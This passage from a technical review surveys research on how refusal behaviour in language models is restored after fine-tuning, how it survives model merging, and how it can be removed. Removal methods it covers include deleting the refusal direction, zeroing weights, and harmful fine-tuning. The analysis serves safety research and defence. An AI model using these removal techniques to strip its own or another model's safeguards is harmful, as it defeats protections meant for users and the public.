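where t is the change that the task needs, s is the safety vector, and λ is how much of it fine-tuning removed. Adding γs leaves θ(aligned) + t − (λ − γ)s. If γ equals λ, the loss cancels. If fine-tuning removed 0.4 of the safety vector and the developer adds 0.5, the model ends up with 0.1 more of it than it had at first.

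The algebra always works, because anyone can split any update into a part along s and a remainder. Whether refusal comes back depends on several assumptions about behavior:

- The part along s accounts for the lost refusals, and the remainder does not harm them.
- Adding s leaves the new skill alone.
- The developer can choose a suitable γ without knowing λ.
- The vector affects refusal in roughly the same way at the new weights as at the old ones.

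To obtain the safety vector s, Bhardwaj and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers and subtracted the resulting weights from the original ones. They did not use the alignment update as s because it contains much besides safety. Their vector is therefore the reverse of the weight change caused by harmful training. RESTA relies on the assumption that training on harmless data damages refusal in much the same direction as harmful training does.

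They fine-tuned the model separately on instructions in Chinese, Hindi and English, on code, and on mathematics. GPT-4 then judged the answers to 550 harmful questions. On average, 33.6% of answers were harmful after LoRA and 22.2% after full fine-tuning, compared with 2.2% for the original model. Adding half of the safety vector lowered these rates to 13.2% and 4.7%. The 100 questions used to make the vector came from the same set of 550, so three other question sets provide a better test. On those, harmful answers fell from 18.6% to 6.2% after LoRA and from 9.2% to 1.6% after full fine-tuning.

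The vector came from English examples and helped less in other languages. When asked the questions in Chinese, LoRA models gave harmful answers 55.1% of the time without the vector and 37.8% with it.

The repair lowered scores on the newly learned tasks only slightly, by an average of 2.4% of their value after LoRA and 0.5% after full fine-tuning. The largest drop after LoRA was in coding, from 15.9% to 14.6%, which is two problems out of 164. The researchers did not report how often the repaired models refused harmless requests, although a vector that reverses harmful training could easily cause such refusals.

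### Adding only part of the vector

Later tests found that RESTA can reduce a model's performance much more than earlier tests showed. Harmful fine-tuning changes more than refusal, and RESTA reverses those other changes too. Three methods try to isolate the part that restores safety.

In *A safety realignment framework via subspace-oriented model fusion for large language models* (2024), Yi, Zheng and colleagues look for the harmful part of the task update instead of adding a safety vector. They attach a switch to each entry of the update and train the switches on pairs of safe and unsafe answers. Where a switch is off, the weight returns to its value in the aligned model. The switches can only be on or off in one version, but can take values in between in another.

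They had GPT-3.5 compare each model's answers with those of an unaligned base model, and scored each model by how often GPT-3.5 judged its answers less harmful. (Some scores are negative, so they are presumably wins minus losses.) On a sample of the RESTA questions, an aligned 7-billion-parameter model scored 76.2 before LoRA fine-tuning and 37.2 after. RESTA raised the score to 52.1, and the two versions of the switches raised it to 70.1 and 77.1.

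With full fine-tuning of a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the results were mixed. The switches scored 43.5 and 46.5 on the same questions, better than RESTA's 39.1. RESTA did better on a second set, with its five task scores averaging 46.1, against 38.7 and 44.4 for the switches. (The published table swaps the averages for RESTA and the better switches.) RESTA also cut the model's mathematics accuracy from 15.1% to 2.9%, while the switches kept it above 15%.

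The comparison favors the switches because they received further safety training and RESTA did not. But the choice of entries also mattered. DARE, which drops random entries and scales up the rest, left the larger model at 39.8 on the first set of questions.

Low-rank safety subspace fusion (*LSSF*; Zhou, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) adds a safety vector, as RESTA does, but filters it first. Zhou, Qiu and colleagues build the vector by reversing the weight change from fine-tuning on 500 harmful examples. They then run 128 harmful requests paired with refusals through the aligned model and use SVD to find each layer's main output directions. They add only the part of the safety vector that lies along those directions. Wei and colleagues used the same kind of subspace to look for directions that matter for refusal.

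The table compares the two methods on models whose fine-tuning data included harmful examples. For each model, the first two tasks are sorting news articles by topic and sorting questions by topic, both after LoRA fine-tuning. The third is answering medical questions after full fine-tuning, scored by how much wording the answers share with reference answers.

| Model and task | Task score, no repair → RESTA → LSSF | Harmful requests refused, no repair → RESTA → LSSF |
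|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, news | 0.91 → 0.92 → 0.92 | 19% → 92% → 93% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, questions | 0.68 → 0.63 → 0.68 | 12% → 81% → 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, medicine | 0.44 → 0.34 → 0.42 | 15% → 95% → 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, news | 0.86 → 0.69 → 0.85 | 12% → 72% → 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, questions | 0.63 → 0.25 → 0.64 | 12% → 62% → 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medicine | 0.44 → 0.18 → 0.42 | 12% → 97% → 99% |

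Filtering made almost no difference for Qwen on news but a very large difference for Llama on questions, where the unfiltered vector destroyed most of the new skill.

A second experiment gives better evidence that refusal does not need what the filter removes. Zhou and colleagues trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a dataset of jailbreaks. Refusal on one benchmark rose from 87% to 98%, but the score for following instructions fell from 81.7% to 35.0%, and a score for difficult reasoning fell from 68.3% to 20.0%. When they added only the part of this update that the filter kept to the original model, refusal again reached 98%, and the other two scores stayed at 81.9% and 68.5%.

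It is less clear how small the filtered part is. The researchers choose the number of directions by entropy. If pᵢ is the share of the activations' squared length along direction i, each direction contributes −pᵢ log pᵢ, and they keep the strongest directions until their contributions exceed a set fraction of the total. With shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the first direction supplies 31% of the entropy and the first two supply 71%, so a threshold of 80% keeps all three. When all the kept directions were weighted equally, refusal came close to 100% at thresholds above 80%. At a threshold of 50%, safety came close to the aligned model's once they raised the strongest direction's weight from 1 to above 2.5 and gave the others progressively smaller weights. A high threshold can include many directions that the model also uses for ordinary text. Projection and weighting also change the vector's length,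 so, as with Safe LoRA, a fair test must compare the result with the whole vector scaled to the same length.

Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, isolate weights instead of directions. They want to make a model refuse one kind of harmful request at a time, such as requests for help with crime. They rank the MLP output channels (the columns of the matrix that writes to the residual stream) by how much each affects whether the next words resemble a refusal or an agreement to help. They keep the top 15% or 20%, which hold less than 5% of the model's parameters. Then they train two copies of the model, one to refuse and one to comply, changing only those channels, and use the difference between the copies as the update.

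For crime, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct originally refused 42.2% of harmful requests and 1.2% of harmless ones. Updating all the MLP output channels raised these rates to 86.0% and 15.4%. The restricted update raised them to 83.6% and 2.6%, which avoided most of the over-refusal. But for sexual content, the restricted update led the model to wrongly refuse more harmless requests than the full update did (7.2% against 3.8%), with nearly the same rate of correct refusals.

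The researchers also trained the lowest-ranked channels with the same settings. In Llama, the rate of correct refusals was on average 20 percentage points lower than after training the top-ranked channels. In Gemma-3-4B, the gap was about 4 points, and on health topics training the lowest-ranked channels produced more correct refusals but also many more mistaken ones. Yu and colleagues found something similar when they trained random neurons. The choice of weights affects how well an update adds correct refusals without adding mistaken ones, but a model can learn to refuse through many different weights.

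### Whether one vector can serve every model

In *You Snooze, You Lose*, Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) conclude that no fixed direction can make an arbitrary update safe, which would mean that developers cannot compute a safety vector once and reuse it. They trained pairs of LoRA updates in eight professional domains, including medicine and law. One update in each pair was trained on domain data alone, and the other on the same data plus safety examples. Subtracting the first from the second shows what safety training added in that domain. In Qwen2.5-7B, these differences had a mean cosine similarity of only 0.028 across domains.

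The differences could still share a useful part despite a low cosine. Suppose each difference is the sum of the same shared vector and a remainder that is perpendicular to it and to the other remainders. If the differences have equal lengths, the cosine between two of them is the shared vector's squared length divided by the squared length of a difference. A cosine of 0.028 would make the shared vector about 17% as long as each difference. Two training runs on different data differ in many ways unrelated to safety, so a small shared part might be enough for refusal. The updates trained with safety data were also more similar across domains than those trained without it (cosines of 0.085 and 0.034), as expected if they shared such a part.

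The starting models in this study were also base models with no safety training, so each update had to create refusal behavior from scratch. RESTA repairs models that used to refuse, and restoring refusal may require a simpler and more uniform change than creating it.

Arazzi and colleagues propose replacing the fixed vector with a network that computes a correction for each unsafe LoRA update. Across seven models, this reduced attack success from about 70% to 13% and kept about 88% of the domain knowledge. On 14 updates published by others, the share of coherent harmful answers fell less, from 49.2% to 34.9%. Training the network also requires many pairs of safe and unsafe updates, with a new set for each base model.

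### How merging methods combine updates

Merging two models fine-tuned from the same base means combining their updates (the changes fine-tuning made to the weights) and adding the result to the base. Task arithmetic adds the updates together, often after scaling them. Plain averaging takes the mean of the models' weights, which is the same as adding half of each update to the base. It treats every weight alike, so a large change that is important to one model's behavior shrinks to about half its size when the other model barely changed that weight.

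*TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) tries to prevent this in three steps. It first sets the smallest changes in each update to zero, usually keeping the largest 20%. For each weight, it then adds up the remaining changes and takes the sign of the total. Finally, it averages only the changes with that sign. Keeping the largest 20% preserved average performance on eleven tasks, but that result doesn't show whether it also preserves refusal.

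On image classification with a small vision model, TIES averaged 72.4% accuracy, compared with 65.8% for plain averaging and 60.4% for task arithmetic with its recommended scaling. The separate fine-tuned models averaged 90.5%. With one small language model, though, task arithmetic did better than TIES, 73.2% to 69.7%.

An example with two weights and no trimming shows what can go wrong. Suppose one update is a = (0.4, 0.4) and the other is b = (0.1, −0.1). They are orthogonal, since 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.4 × (−0.1) = 0. Averaging them gives (0.25, 0.15), which is half of a plus half of b.

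Sign election treats them differently. On the first weight both changes are positive, and their mean is 0.25. On the second, the changes add up to 0.3, so the positive sign wins, and the method discards b's −0.1 and keeps 0.40. The result is (0.25, 0.40). Projecting it onto each update shows how much of each survived:

- along a: (0.25 × 0.4 + 0.40 × 0.4) / 0.32 = 0.81
- along b: (0.25 × 0.1 − 0.40 × 0.1) / 0.02 = −0.75

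The merged model has most of update a and has moved in the opposite direction from update b. If b was the safety update, the merge may weaken refusal even though a and b were perpendicular.

Now let a be (0.57, 0) and b be (0, −0.14). The updates are about the same length as before and still orthogonal, but they change different weights. Sign election keeps both in full because their signs don't conflict at any weight, while averaging still halves them. So orthogonality alone doesn't make updates composable. For TIES, it matters whether the updates change the same weights. A safety update concentrated in weights that other training doesn't change would survive a TIES merge well.

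### Two safety behaviors in one model

Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) demonstrate the problem in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, using two real updates to Gemma-3-1B, a small chat model from Google. They fine-tuned one copy to sort medical prompts into four levels of harmfulness, using about 9,000 examples, and another to refuse adversarial prompts, using about 262,000. The two updates were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.011, but the refusal update was four to five times as long in every layer.

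The researchers merged the two copies with equal weights in four ways. SLERP moves along an arc between two models, but these models were so similar that it worked like averaging. DARE-TIES randomly drops some of the weight changes before applying TIES. Because there was so much more refusal data, they also repeated the experiment with 9,000 refusal examples.

| Model | Harm level correct | Adversarial prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered | Harm level correct, matched data | Adversarial prompts refused, matched data |
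|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to classify | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% | 77.0% | 0.8% |
| Trained to refuse | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% | 0.4% | 77.0% |
| Plain average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% | 10.5% | 58.8% |
| SLERP | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% | 10.5% | 58.8% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% | 0.4% | 69.2% |
| DARE-TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% | 20.0% | 29.2% |

In the main experiment, every merge kept refusal and lost classification. Choudhary and colleagues attribute this to the size of the refusal update. Its sign was kept in 73.5% of the sign conflicts, much as the longer update's sign was in the two-weight example.

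With equal amounts of data, classification still collapsed in three of the four merges, which weakens the explanation that refusal dominated because the refusal copy had more training examples. The DARE-TIES merge instead lost most of the refusals and recovered a little classification. The researchers consider this further support for the size of the weight changes as the cause, because the smaller dataset produced far fewer large changes. But the smaller dataset also produced a model that refused less before merging. Merging the original models after scaling their updates to equal length would be a cleaner test, which the researchers leave to future work.

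The sizes of the updates cannot fully explain the result of the plain average, which adds half of each update regardless of size. Half of the classification update might be too little to produce correct labels, even without any refusal update. Adding only half of the classification update to the original model would test this.

The two behaviors may also conflict, because a model that refuses a prompt cannot give it a harm level. Guessing among the four levels would score about 25% if they were equally common, so the merged models' low scores suggest that many answers contained no valid label. The unmodified model scored 0.3% on the same test, presumably for the same reason. The low scores therefore do not show that merging destroyed the model's internal harm recognition. The behaviors also fail the formal condition for composability, which assumes that each update has its own inputs.

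Choudhary and colleagues then looked for the attention heads that each behavior needs. Classification needed 76 of the 104 heads and refusal needed 63, with 46 in common. Two random sets of these sizes would also share 46 on average, so the overlap is not evidence for or against a relationship between the behaviors. Between 49% and 65% of the heads needed for classification were still necessary in the merged model, yet accuracy stayed below 13%. A merge can therefore leave a behavior's components in place and still lose the behavior if it changes what they compute.

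### Merging specialist models into aligned ones

Developers more often merge an aligned model with one specialized in a particular skill. *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (Hammoud and colleagues, 2024) drew attention to the safety risk of doing this. It found that simple merging with skill models weakened an aligned model's safety, according to *When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026). As a remedy, the 2024 study used synthetic safety data to optimize each merge.

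Ma and colleagues tested how much the outcome depends on the models. They merged three chat models with a mathematics specialist and, separately, with an "uncensored" version whose creators had removed the refusal direction. They used four merging methods at five strengths and gave each merged model 400 harmful requests. An answer counted as harmful only if two judges agreed.

Before merging, the harm rate was 20% for Qwen2.5-7B, 17% for Llama-3.1-8B and 48% for Mistral-7B. Merging in the mathematics specialist did not raise the rate for Qwen or Llama at any merging strength. The rate fell to as low as 9% for Qwen and 7% for Llama, but the researchers found that this drop was mostly an artifact of how the judges scored copyright requests. Merging in the uncensored version raised the rate to as much as 61% for Qwen and 54% for Llama. For Mistral, both merges raised the rate, to between 51%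 and 65%. The four merging methods gave nearly identical results, so the pair of models mattered more than the method.

A low harm rate on fixed requests did not guarantee a low rate when the researchers used an automated search to find adversarial wordings. On 50 requests, the search raised the harm rate of one mathematics merge of Qwen from 10% to 28%, and that of the matching Llama merge from 6% to 12%. Qwen already had this weakness before merging, since the search raised its own rate from 24% to 48%.

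Merging can also reduce the damage that fine-tuning does to refusal. Yi and colleagues fine-tuned four models on different tasks from the same aligned model, then merged them. The fine-tuned models averaged 37.2 on the harmlessness score, and the four merged models scored from 33.0 (merged with DARE) to 56.9 (with task arithmetic). Training switches for the merged models raised their scores to between 69.7 and 82.6, close to or above the aligned model's 76.2.

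Ma and colleagues also tried to predict from the weights alone which specialists would damage refusal. For each model, they subtracted the uncensored version's weights from the model's own and took the strongest output directions of the difference as a safety subspace. The mathematics and code specialists had about 0.1% of their updates' squared length in this subspace, roughly what a random update would have in eight directions out of several thousand. The uncensored version had 99%, mostly because it was used to define the subspace.

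Projecting the uncensored version's update out of the subspace before merging restored safety. In Qwen, the harm rate fell from 46% to 18%, and mathematics accuracy stayed at 80%. However, the projection removed 99% of the update, so the merged model was nearly the original Qwen and, as expected, was as safe and as good at mathematics as before. The test therefore doesn't show that the method can separate a useful skill from damage to refusal within one update.

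Two other specialists are more informative. One was trained on ordinary Alpaca instructions and had 3.4% of its squared length in the subspace. Merging it raised Qwen's harm rate from 20% to 28%, and projection did not lower it. The other was trained on examples that discourage refusal. Only 0.1% of its squared length lay in the subspace, the same as for the mathematics specialist, yet merging it raised the harm rate to 47%, and projection lowered this only to 45%. As in the three-weight example, but now in a real model, an update nearly perpendicular to the safety update still undoes refusal.

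### Merging by layer or by neuron

Two other methods are based on the assumption that safety and a new skill conflict in specific parts of a model. SafeMERGE (Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) locates the conflict in particular layers and merges only selected ones. LED-Merging (2025) locates it in individual neurons. According to Choudhary and colleagues, LED-Merging uses gradients to find the important neurons and isolates the conflicting updates.

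In Ma and colleagues' test with the uncensored version, SafeMERGE discarded the new update in the layers where it lay inside the safety subspace. This returned the harm rate to its original level and preserved mathematics accuracy, as projection did. But the overlap was about the same in every layer, so selecting layers had the same effect as removing the whole update. A harder test would use a specialist that damages refusal in some layers and stores its skill in others. Zong and colleagues' transplant experiments suggest that such a division may be rare, since most refusals in their Llama pair needed several blocks of layers together.

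LED-Merging depends on finding the right neurons. Li and colleagues found that sets of safety neurons vary with the data used to find them, so the method could protect refusal of one kind of harm but not another. Choudhary and colleagues suggest trying LED-Merging on their two Gemma models to preserve harm classification.

### Conditions for clean composition

Taken together, these experiments suggest that refusal and another skill will combine cleanly when four conditions hold.

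**The models share a base.** Song and Zheng give a bound that shows why. If L is the most sharply that a loss curves, the loss of the averaged model exceeds the mean of the two models' losses by at most

(L / 8) × ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖².

Doubling the distance between the models quadruples the possible excess, but models fine-tuned from the same base usually stay close together. Even so, the bound guarantees little about refusal if one model refuses well and the other hardly refuses at all, because the mean of their losses is already high.

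**The updates interfere little.** Developers can check for interference directly by adding one update at a time and testing the model on inputs meant for the other. Low cosine similarity is not enough, as the Gemma and Qwen merges show. Two safety updates can also interfere with each other. When Kasliwal and colleagues merged their updates for sexual content and health in Gemma-3-4B, correct refusals fell from 88.2% to 82.2% for sexual content and from 53.0% to 39.6% for health. Mistaken refusals also fell, from about 6% to 1.6%, so the merged model refused both harmful and harmless requests less often.

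**Comparable update sizes** matter most for TIES and related methods, because the larger update tends to determine which signs are elected. Scaling the updates to equal length before merging should help, but it does not guarantee equal influence, because a short update can have a strong effect.

RESTA adds half of a safety vector, which relies on behavior changing roughly in proportion to the update. When Bhardwaj and colleagues increased the amount toward the full vector in one Chinese model, safety rose to the level of the original Llama 2 and task performance barely changed. Other cases are far from proportional. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) blends two chat models back toward their base versions in steps. Scores on a test of toxic text worsened as the share of base weights grew, then leveled off near the base models' scores.

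The plain average in the Gemma study, which applied half of each update, kept most of the gain in refusal but little of the gain in classification. The original model refused 28.7% of adversarial prompts, the refusal-trained copy 88.0%, and the averaged model 81.1%, which is 88% of the gain from refusal training. The averaged model kept only 16% of the gain from classification training, though the refusal update may have suppressed some of the labels. A developer who merges models therefore has to measure both refusal and the new skill at several strengths, because the result at one strength poorly predicts the result at another.

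## Whether concentrated safety is easier to destroy

If a small update can carry refusal into a model, someone else may be able to take it out just as easily. Several research groups have drawn this warning from the experiments on where refusal resides, and some now train models so that refusal depends on more of the network. Their reasoning has four premises:

1. Refusal depends on a small region of the model.
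2. Anyone who holds the weights can find that region.
3. Changing it leaves the model's other abilities intact.
4. Spreading refusal over more of the model would make it more expensive to remove.

### Finding a small region and changing it

There is good evidence that changing a small region can be enough to destroy safety behavior. In addition to the removal experiments of Wei, Arditi and their colleagues, Karamat and Chamon zeroed only 0.19% of the weights in Llama-2-7B-Chat, all in the matrices that write the MLPs' output to the residual stream, and attack success was then 53%. Li, Su and colleagues found that different datasets identify different weights as important for safety, which suggests that no such region is stable. This instability is a bigger problem for defenders than for attackers, because a developer has to guard every region whose removal would work, while an attacker needs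 only one.

Finding a region takes little data and compute. Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction without any training, using activations from only a few hundred prompts. People who can only send prompts to a model can't do this, but they may exploit the same concentration without knowing about it. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) found that all six kinds of jailbreak prompt they tested reduced activity along the refusal direction, by up to 83%.

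The reduction could be a side effect, because a model that is about to comply will show little refusal signal, whatever the cause. Coalson and Hong checked this for one attack on a version of Gemma-2-9B. The attack lowered the refusal signal by 96.4% and succeeded 82% of the time. When they restored the missing signal, the attack never succeeded, while adding a random vector of the same length left the success rate at 80%. This suggests that the attack worked by weakening the refusal signal. Testing the same restoration on harmless prompts would make the result more convincing, since a strong enough push along the refusal direction makes a model refuse anything.

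It is less clear that other abilities stay intact. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025), Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues removed the refusal direction from the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat. The refusal rate fell from 100% to 20.7%, while the MMLU score fell only from 47.5% to 46.8%. But perplexity on ordinary web text rose from 14.1 to 18.5, so the model had become noticeably worse at predicting text. Perplexity rose less in two small Qwen models. The argument requires only that the model stay capable enough for its harmful answers to be useful, and these scores suggest that it does.

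### Fine-tuning removes refusal without locating it

The main objection to the argument is that an attacker who holds the weights can remove refusal without targeting a particular region. Qi and colleagues removed much of two models' refusal with ten training examples, and Guo and colleagues did so with 25 updates on harmless data. Neither group had to locate refusal first. Lee, Lee and colleagues tested freezing the layers that seemed to matter, but this did not preserve refusal.

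Developers also haven't found a reliable way to stop this. *TamperBench* (2026) covers 21 open-weight models and nine ways of tampering with them, and it found that current defenses built in during alignment largely failed. Whether chat models resisted tampering better or worse than base models depended on the model family, and Llama 3 and Qwen3 showed opposite results.

An attacker can choose the cheapest method. Suppose a targeted edit costs $1 in computing time and fine-tuning costs $5. If developers spread refusal across more of the weights until the edit costs $100, the attacker will fine-tune instead, and removing refusal will cost only $4 more than before. So even if concentration explains why targeted edits are cheap, it may not explain why refusal is fragile.

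Concentration may also cause the fragility under fine-tuning. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that alignment occupies a few directions with sharp curvature, where a small change in the weights does a lot of damage. Fine-tuning may avoid these directions at first, but the curvature of its own loss gradually bends its path toward them. The paper derives a law in which the damage grows with the fourth power of training time, so training twice as long does 16 times the damage. The drift is like the motion of a ball accelerating steadily from rest, which covers a distance proportional to the square of the time. If the damage grows with the square of the distance, it grows with the fourth power of the time.

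The evidence on curvature conflicts. Guo and colleagues used Fisher information, which measures how strongly small weight changes affect a model's output probabilities. They found that alignment had made the safety-related geometry flatter than in their baseline, and that fine-tuning then concentrated the sharpness in late MLP layers, where it disrupted the link between recognizing harm and refusing. On this account, fine-tuning caused at least some of the concentration. The growth law also can't describe a whole training run, because harmfulness usually fell again after the first two passes in the tests by Vishnubhotla and colleagues.

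A more direct test would be to train two versions of a model, one with concentrated refusal and one with spread-out refusal, and fine-tune both on the same harmful examples. None of the studies described here did this.

Some protection against fine-tuning doesn't depend on where refusal is located in the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filters dangerous material out of the pretraining data so that the model learns less of it. The filtered models appeared to withstand a larger amount of adversarial fine-tuning than earlier studies of hazardous biology had tested. But filtering protects only against misuse of the filtered knowledge, so a model still needs refusal for other harmful requests.

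### Spreading refusal over attention heads

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, retrained two Llama and two Qwen chat models on the models' own responses to 256 harmful instructions. At each training step on these responses, they switched off a random half of the attention heads in every layer, so that the models had to learn to refuse without relying on any particular heads. They also trained the models on ordinary instructions, with all the heads on.

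Four automated prompt attacks produced harmful answers 38% to 100% of the time in the original models and 0% to 21% of the time after retraining. When the researchers disabled the heads that contributed most to the refusal direction, harmful answers increased more slowly than before retraining. Retraining had only small side effects, with no score on seven ordinary tests falling by more than 2.5 percentage points. Refusals of harmless prompts rose by two points in one model and fell slightly in the other three.

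The main results compare the retrained models with the originals, not with models that received the same extra training without the dropout. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the additional refusal examples. The results of removing heads are also hard to interpret when many heads are missing. With 200 of its 1,024 heads disabled, one original Qwen model answered 46% of harmful requests with a statement that the user's meaning was unclear. Such an answer is harmless, but it doesn't show that the model can still refuse.

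### Spreading refusal over neurons

*No Single Neuron of Failure* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes distributed safety alignment, a method that works on MLP neurons. It first estimates how much silencing each neuron would raise the loss on refusals. It then silences the 8,000 neurons with the highest estimates and retrains the MLP weights on harmful and ordinary prompts. During training it also switches off a random 15% of the remaining activations, to keep refusal from concentrating in another small group of neurons. After training, all the neurons are active again.

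The researchers tested the method on models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Phi families and on two models that also accept images. To attack each model, they recomputed which neurons mattered most for its refusals and removed about 3,700 of them. The table gives the number of unsafe answers to 313 harmful prompts.

| Model and test | Original | After distributed alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, nothing removed | 14 | 0 |
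| Qwen2.5-7B, neurons removed | 279 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, refusal direction removed | 299 | 289 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, nothing removed | 6 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, neurons removed | 176 | 7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, refusal direction removed | 133 | 17 |

Ordinary abilities did not decline. The Qwen model's accuracy on school mathematics rose from 73.6% to 80.7%, and its rate of mistaken refusals on XSTest went from 4.0% to 4.8%. But the result depended on how many neurons the researchers silenced during training. When they silenced 1,000 instead of 8,000, the model answered only 32.5% of harmless prompts.

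Much of the robustness seems to come from the refusal training. The researchers also trained the Qwen model on the same data without silencing any neurons, and with only one of the two kinds of disruption. With neurons removed, these models gave between 21 and 38 unsafe answers, compared with 279 for the original and 9 for the full method. Ordinary refusal training therefore accounts for at least about 90% of the improvement.

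In another test, Xie and colleagues repeatedly removed the most important neurons until refusal had weakened by a set amount. This took 183 neurons in the original Qwen model. After distributed alignment, it took 8,004, which is about 1.5% of the model's roughly 530,000 MLP neurons. By this measure, distributed alignment made refusal much less concentrated, but refusal still depended on a small share of the neurons.

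The failure against direction removal in Qwen shows how refusal can be spread across many neurons but still lie along one direction. Suppose a model refuses when its neurons together push the residual stream more than 5 units along the refusal direction. A total push of 10 units could come from ten neurons pushing 1 unit each or from a thousand pushing 0.01 units each. Removing the ten strongest neurons leaves no push in the first case and 9.9 units in the second, so only the second model still refuses. Removing the direction eliminates the whole push in both cases, so neither model refuses.

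Like direction removal, fine-tuning can change every neuron's contribution a little. Spreading refusal over neurons should therefore help most against someone who can change only a few weights. Karamat and Chamon consider this kind of threat when they discuss hardware faults in models stored on phones and other devices. But even their 0.19% of the weights is about 13 million, far more than a realistic fault attack would change.

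### Varying how models refuse

Refusals in training data often begin with the same few words. Labunets studied whether this repetition helps explain why a single direction controls refusal. When a model trains on a refusal that starts with token r, the gradient at the last layer for that first token is

Wp − w(r),

where w(r) is the token's output vector and Wp is the average of all tokens' output vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives them. Training moves the activations the opposite way, toward w(r). If every refusal starts with "I", every example pushes toward the same vector.

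This repetition limits the stable rank of the training targets. For the first tokens, the stable rank equals 1 divided by the share of the most common first token, so it is 1.25 if 80% of refusals start with the same token and 16 if 16 first tokens are equally common. The model's activations don't have to follow the targets exactly, but in OLMo-2-1B-Instruct the differences between activations on harmful prompts and the average activation on harmless prompts had a stable rank of only about 1 to 3.

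To test the idea in training, Labunets taught this model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings. Labunets compared the first checkpoint from each run that refused at least 60% of the questions. With more openings, the stable rank was higher in the middle and late layers, and removing the refusal direction caused a smaller drop in refusals. The experiment did not measure ordinary abilities, so any loss of utility is unknown. It also covered only one small model and the removal of one direction. Labunets doubts that varied refusals would be a complete defense.

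Abu Shairah and colleagues changed more than the opening of the answer. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and two small Qwen models on 5,711 ordinary examples and 4,289 harmful prompts with answers that give a neutral overview of the topic, refuse, and then explain why. After the refusal direction was removed, these models still gave safe answers to 91% to 97% of harmful questions, compared with 14% to 21% for the versions without this training. The training itself lowered MMLU by about one point. Removing the direction then did more damage than in the versions without the training, cutting the Llama model's MMLU score from 46.4% to 41.8%.

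This may be partly because the researchers computed the direction from activations at the end of the prompt, when the model is about to write a neutral overview and the refusal is still several sentences away. A direction computed later in the answer might be easier to exploit. The judge also scored answers as safe or unsafe, so an overview that never reached a refusal could still count as safe.

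Even so, both studies suggest that safety is concentrated partly because of how developers write refusals, which they could change. There are probably other causes, since the neurons that Kazemi and colleagues found in base models were there before any refusal training, and a yes-or-no decision can depend on one direction no matter how varied the refusals are.

### Training several refusal directions

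Coalson and Hong tried to keep a model from relying on one direction to refuse. In each of ten rounds, they found a direction that controlled refusal, disabled it along with all the earlier ones, and trained the model to refuse without them. In Llama-3-8B, removing all ten directions from a model trained this way raised attack success only from 0% to 1%. In a control where each round disabled only the newest direction, removing all ten raised it to 97%, so keeping the earlier directions disabled made the difference.

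The 1% figure applies to directions found during training. When Coalson and Hong searched the finished model for a new direction and removed it, attacks succeeded 17% of the time, compared with 93% for the original model. Across five models, the average success rate of six prompt attacks fell from 11–48% to 0.5–4.6%. Accuracy on general tests fell by less than one point. The share of harmless XSTest prompts that the models answered fell from 72% to 46% in Llama 2 and from 100% to 76% in Gemma-2-9B, but rose slightly in Qwen2.5-14B. The XSTest figures are rough because the test had only 50 prompts, and the models had trained on another 200 from the same benchmark.

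Using several directions for refusal does not protect a model against every attack. When an attacker supplied the first words of the answer, the retrained Llama-3-8B still complied with 84% to 88% of harmful requests, apparently because its refusals depended on how the answer began.

The table shows the main attacks that each study tried.

| What the training spreads or varies | Prompt attacks | Removing heads or neurons | Removing a direction | Harmful fine-tuning |
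|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| MLP neurons | Requests hidden in images | Yes | Yes | No |
| Refusal openings | No | No | Yes | No |
| Length and content of refusals | No | No | Yes | No |
| Refusal directions | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The last column matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who can remove neurons or directions can also fine-tune. Users of models behind an API may be able to send only prompts, and there is better evidence that spreading refusal helps in that setting. This evidence comes from the work on heads and directions, but only the work on directions includes a control for the extra training.

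### Whether refusal that can be added can also be removed

Concentrated safety may be fragile because composability and removability appear to be the same property. If a developer can add a safety vector s to a model with weights θ, anyone who has s can subtract it from θ + s and recover θ. A separate LoRA safety update is even easier to remove, since a user can leave it out.

Someone who downloads only the combined weights does not have s, but can estimate it by fine-tuning on harmful answers, as Bhardwaj and colleagues did for RESTA. The vector that RESTA adds to repair refusal can therefore be subtracted to remove it.

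Subtraction doesn't require s to be small, though. The chat vector covers an entire alignment update, and anyone with the base model can subtract it just as exactly. Any weight update can be added or subtracted, so being able to subtract one is little evidence about whether refusal is concentrated.

Composability also requires refusal to survive when a developer adds other updates, most of which have nothing to do with safety. Surviving an attack means withstanding an update chosen to do damage. A small update δ changes a model's refusal score by about g · δ, where g is the score's gradient. The most harmful update of a given length points directly against g. A random update of the same length typically changes the score by only 1/√d as much in a model with d weights, or a thousandth as much when d is one million. This ratio is the same whether g has a few large entries or many small ones.

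Real merges are not random, but the Qwen merges of Ma, Shi and colleagues show the same contrast. Merging with the mathematics specialist did not raise the harm rate, while merging with the uncensored version raised it sharply. Safety can therefore survive merges with useful models and still be easy to remove, so surviving those merges is not evidence that it resists attack.

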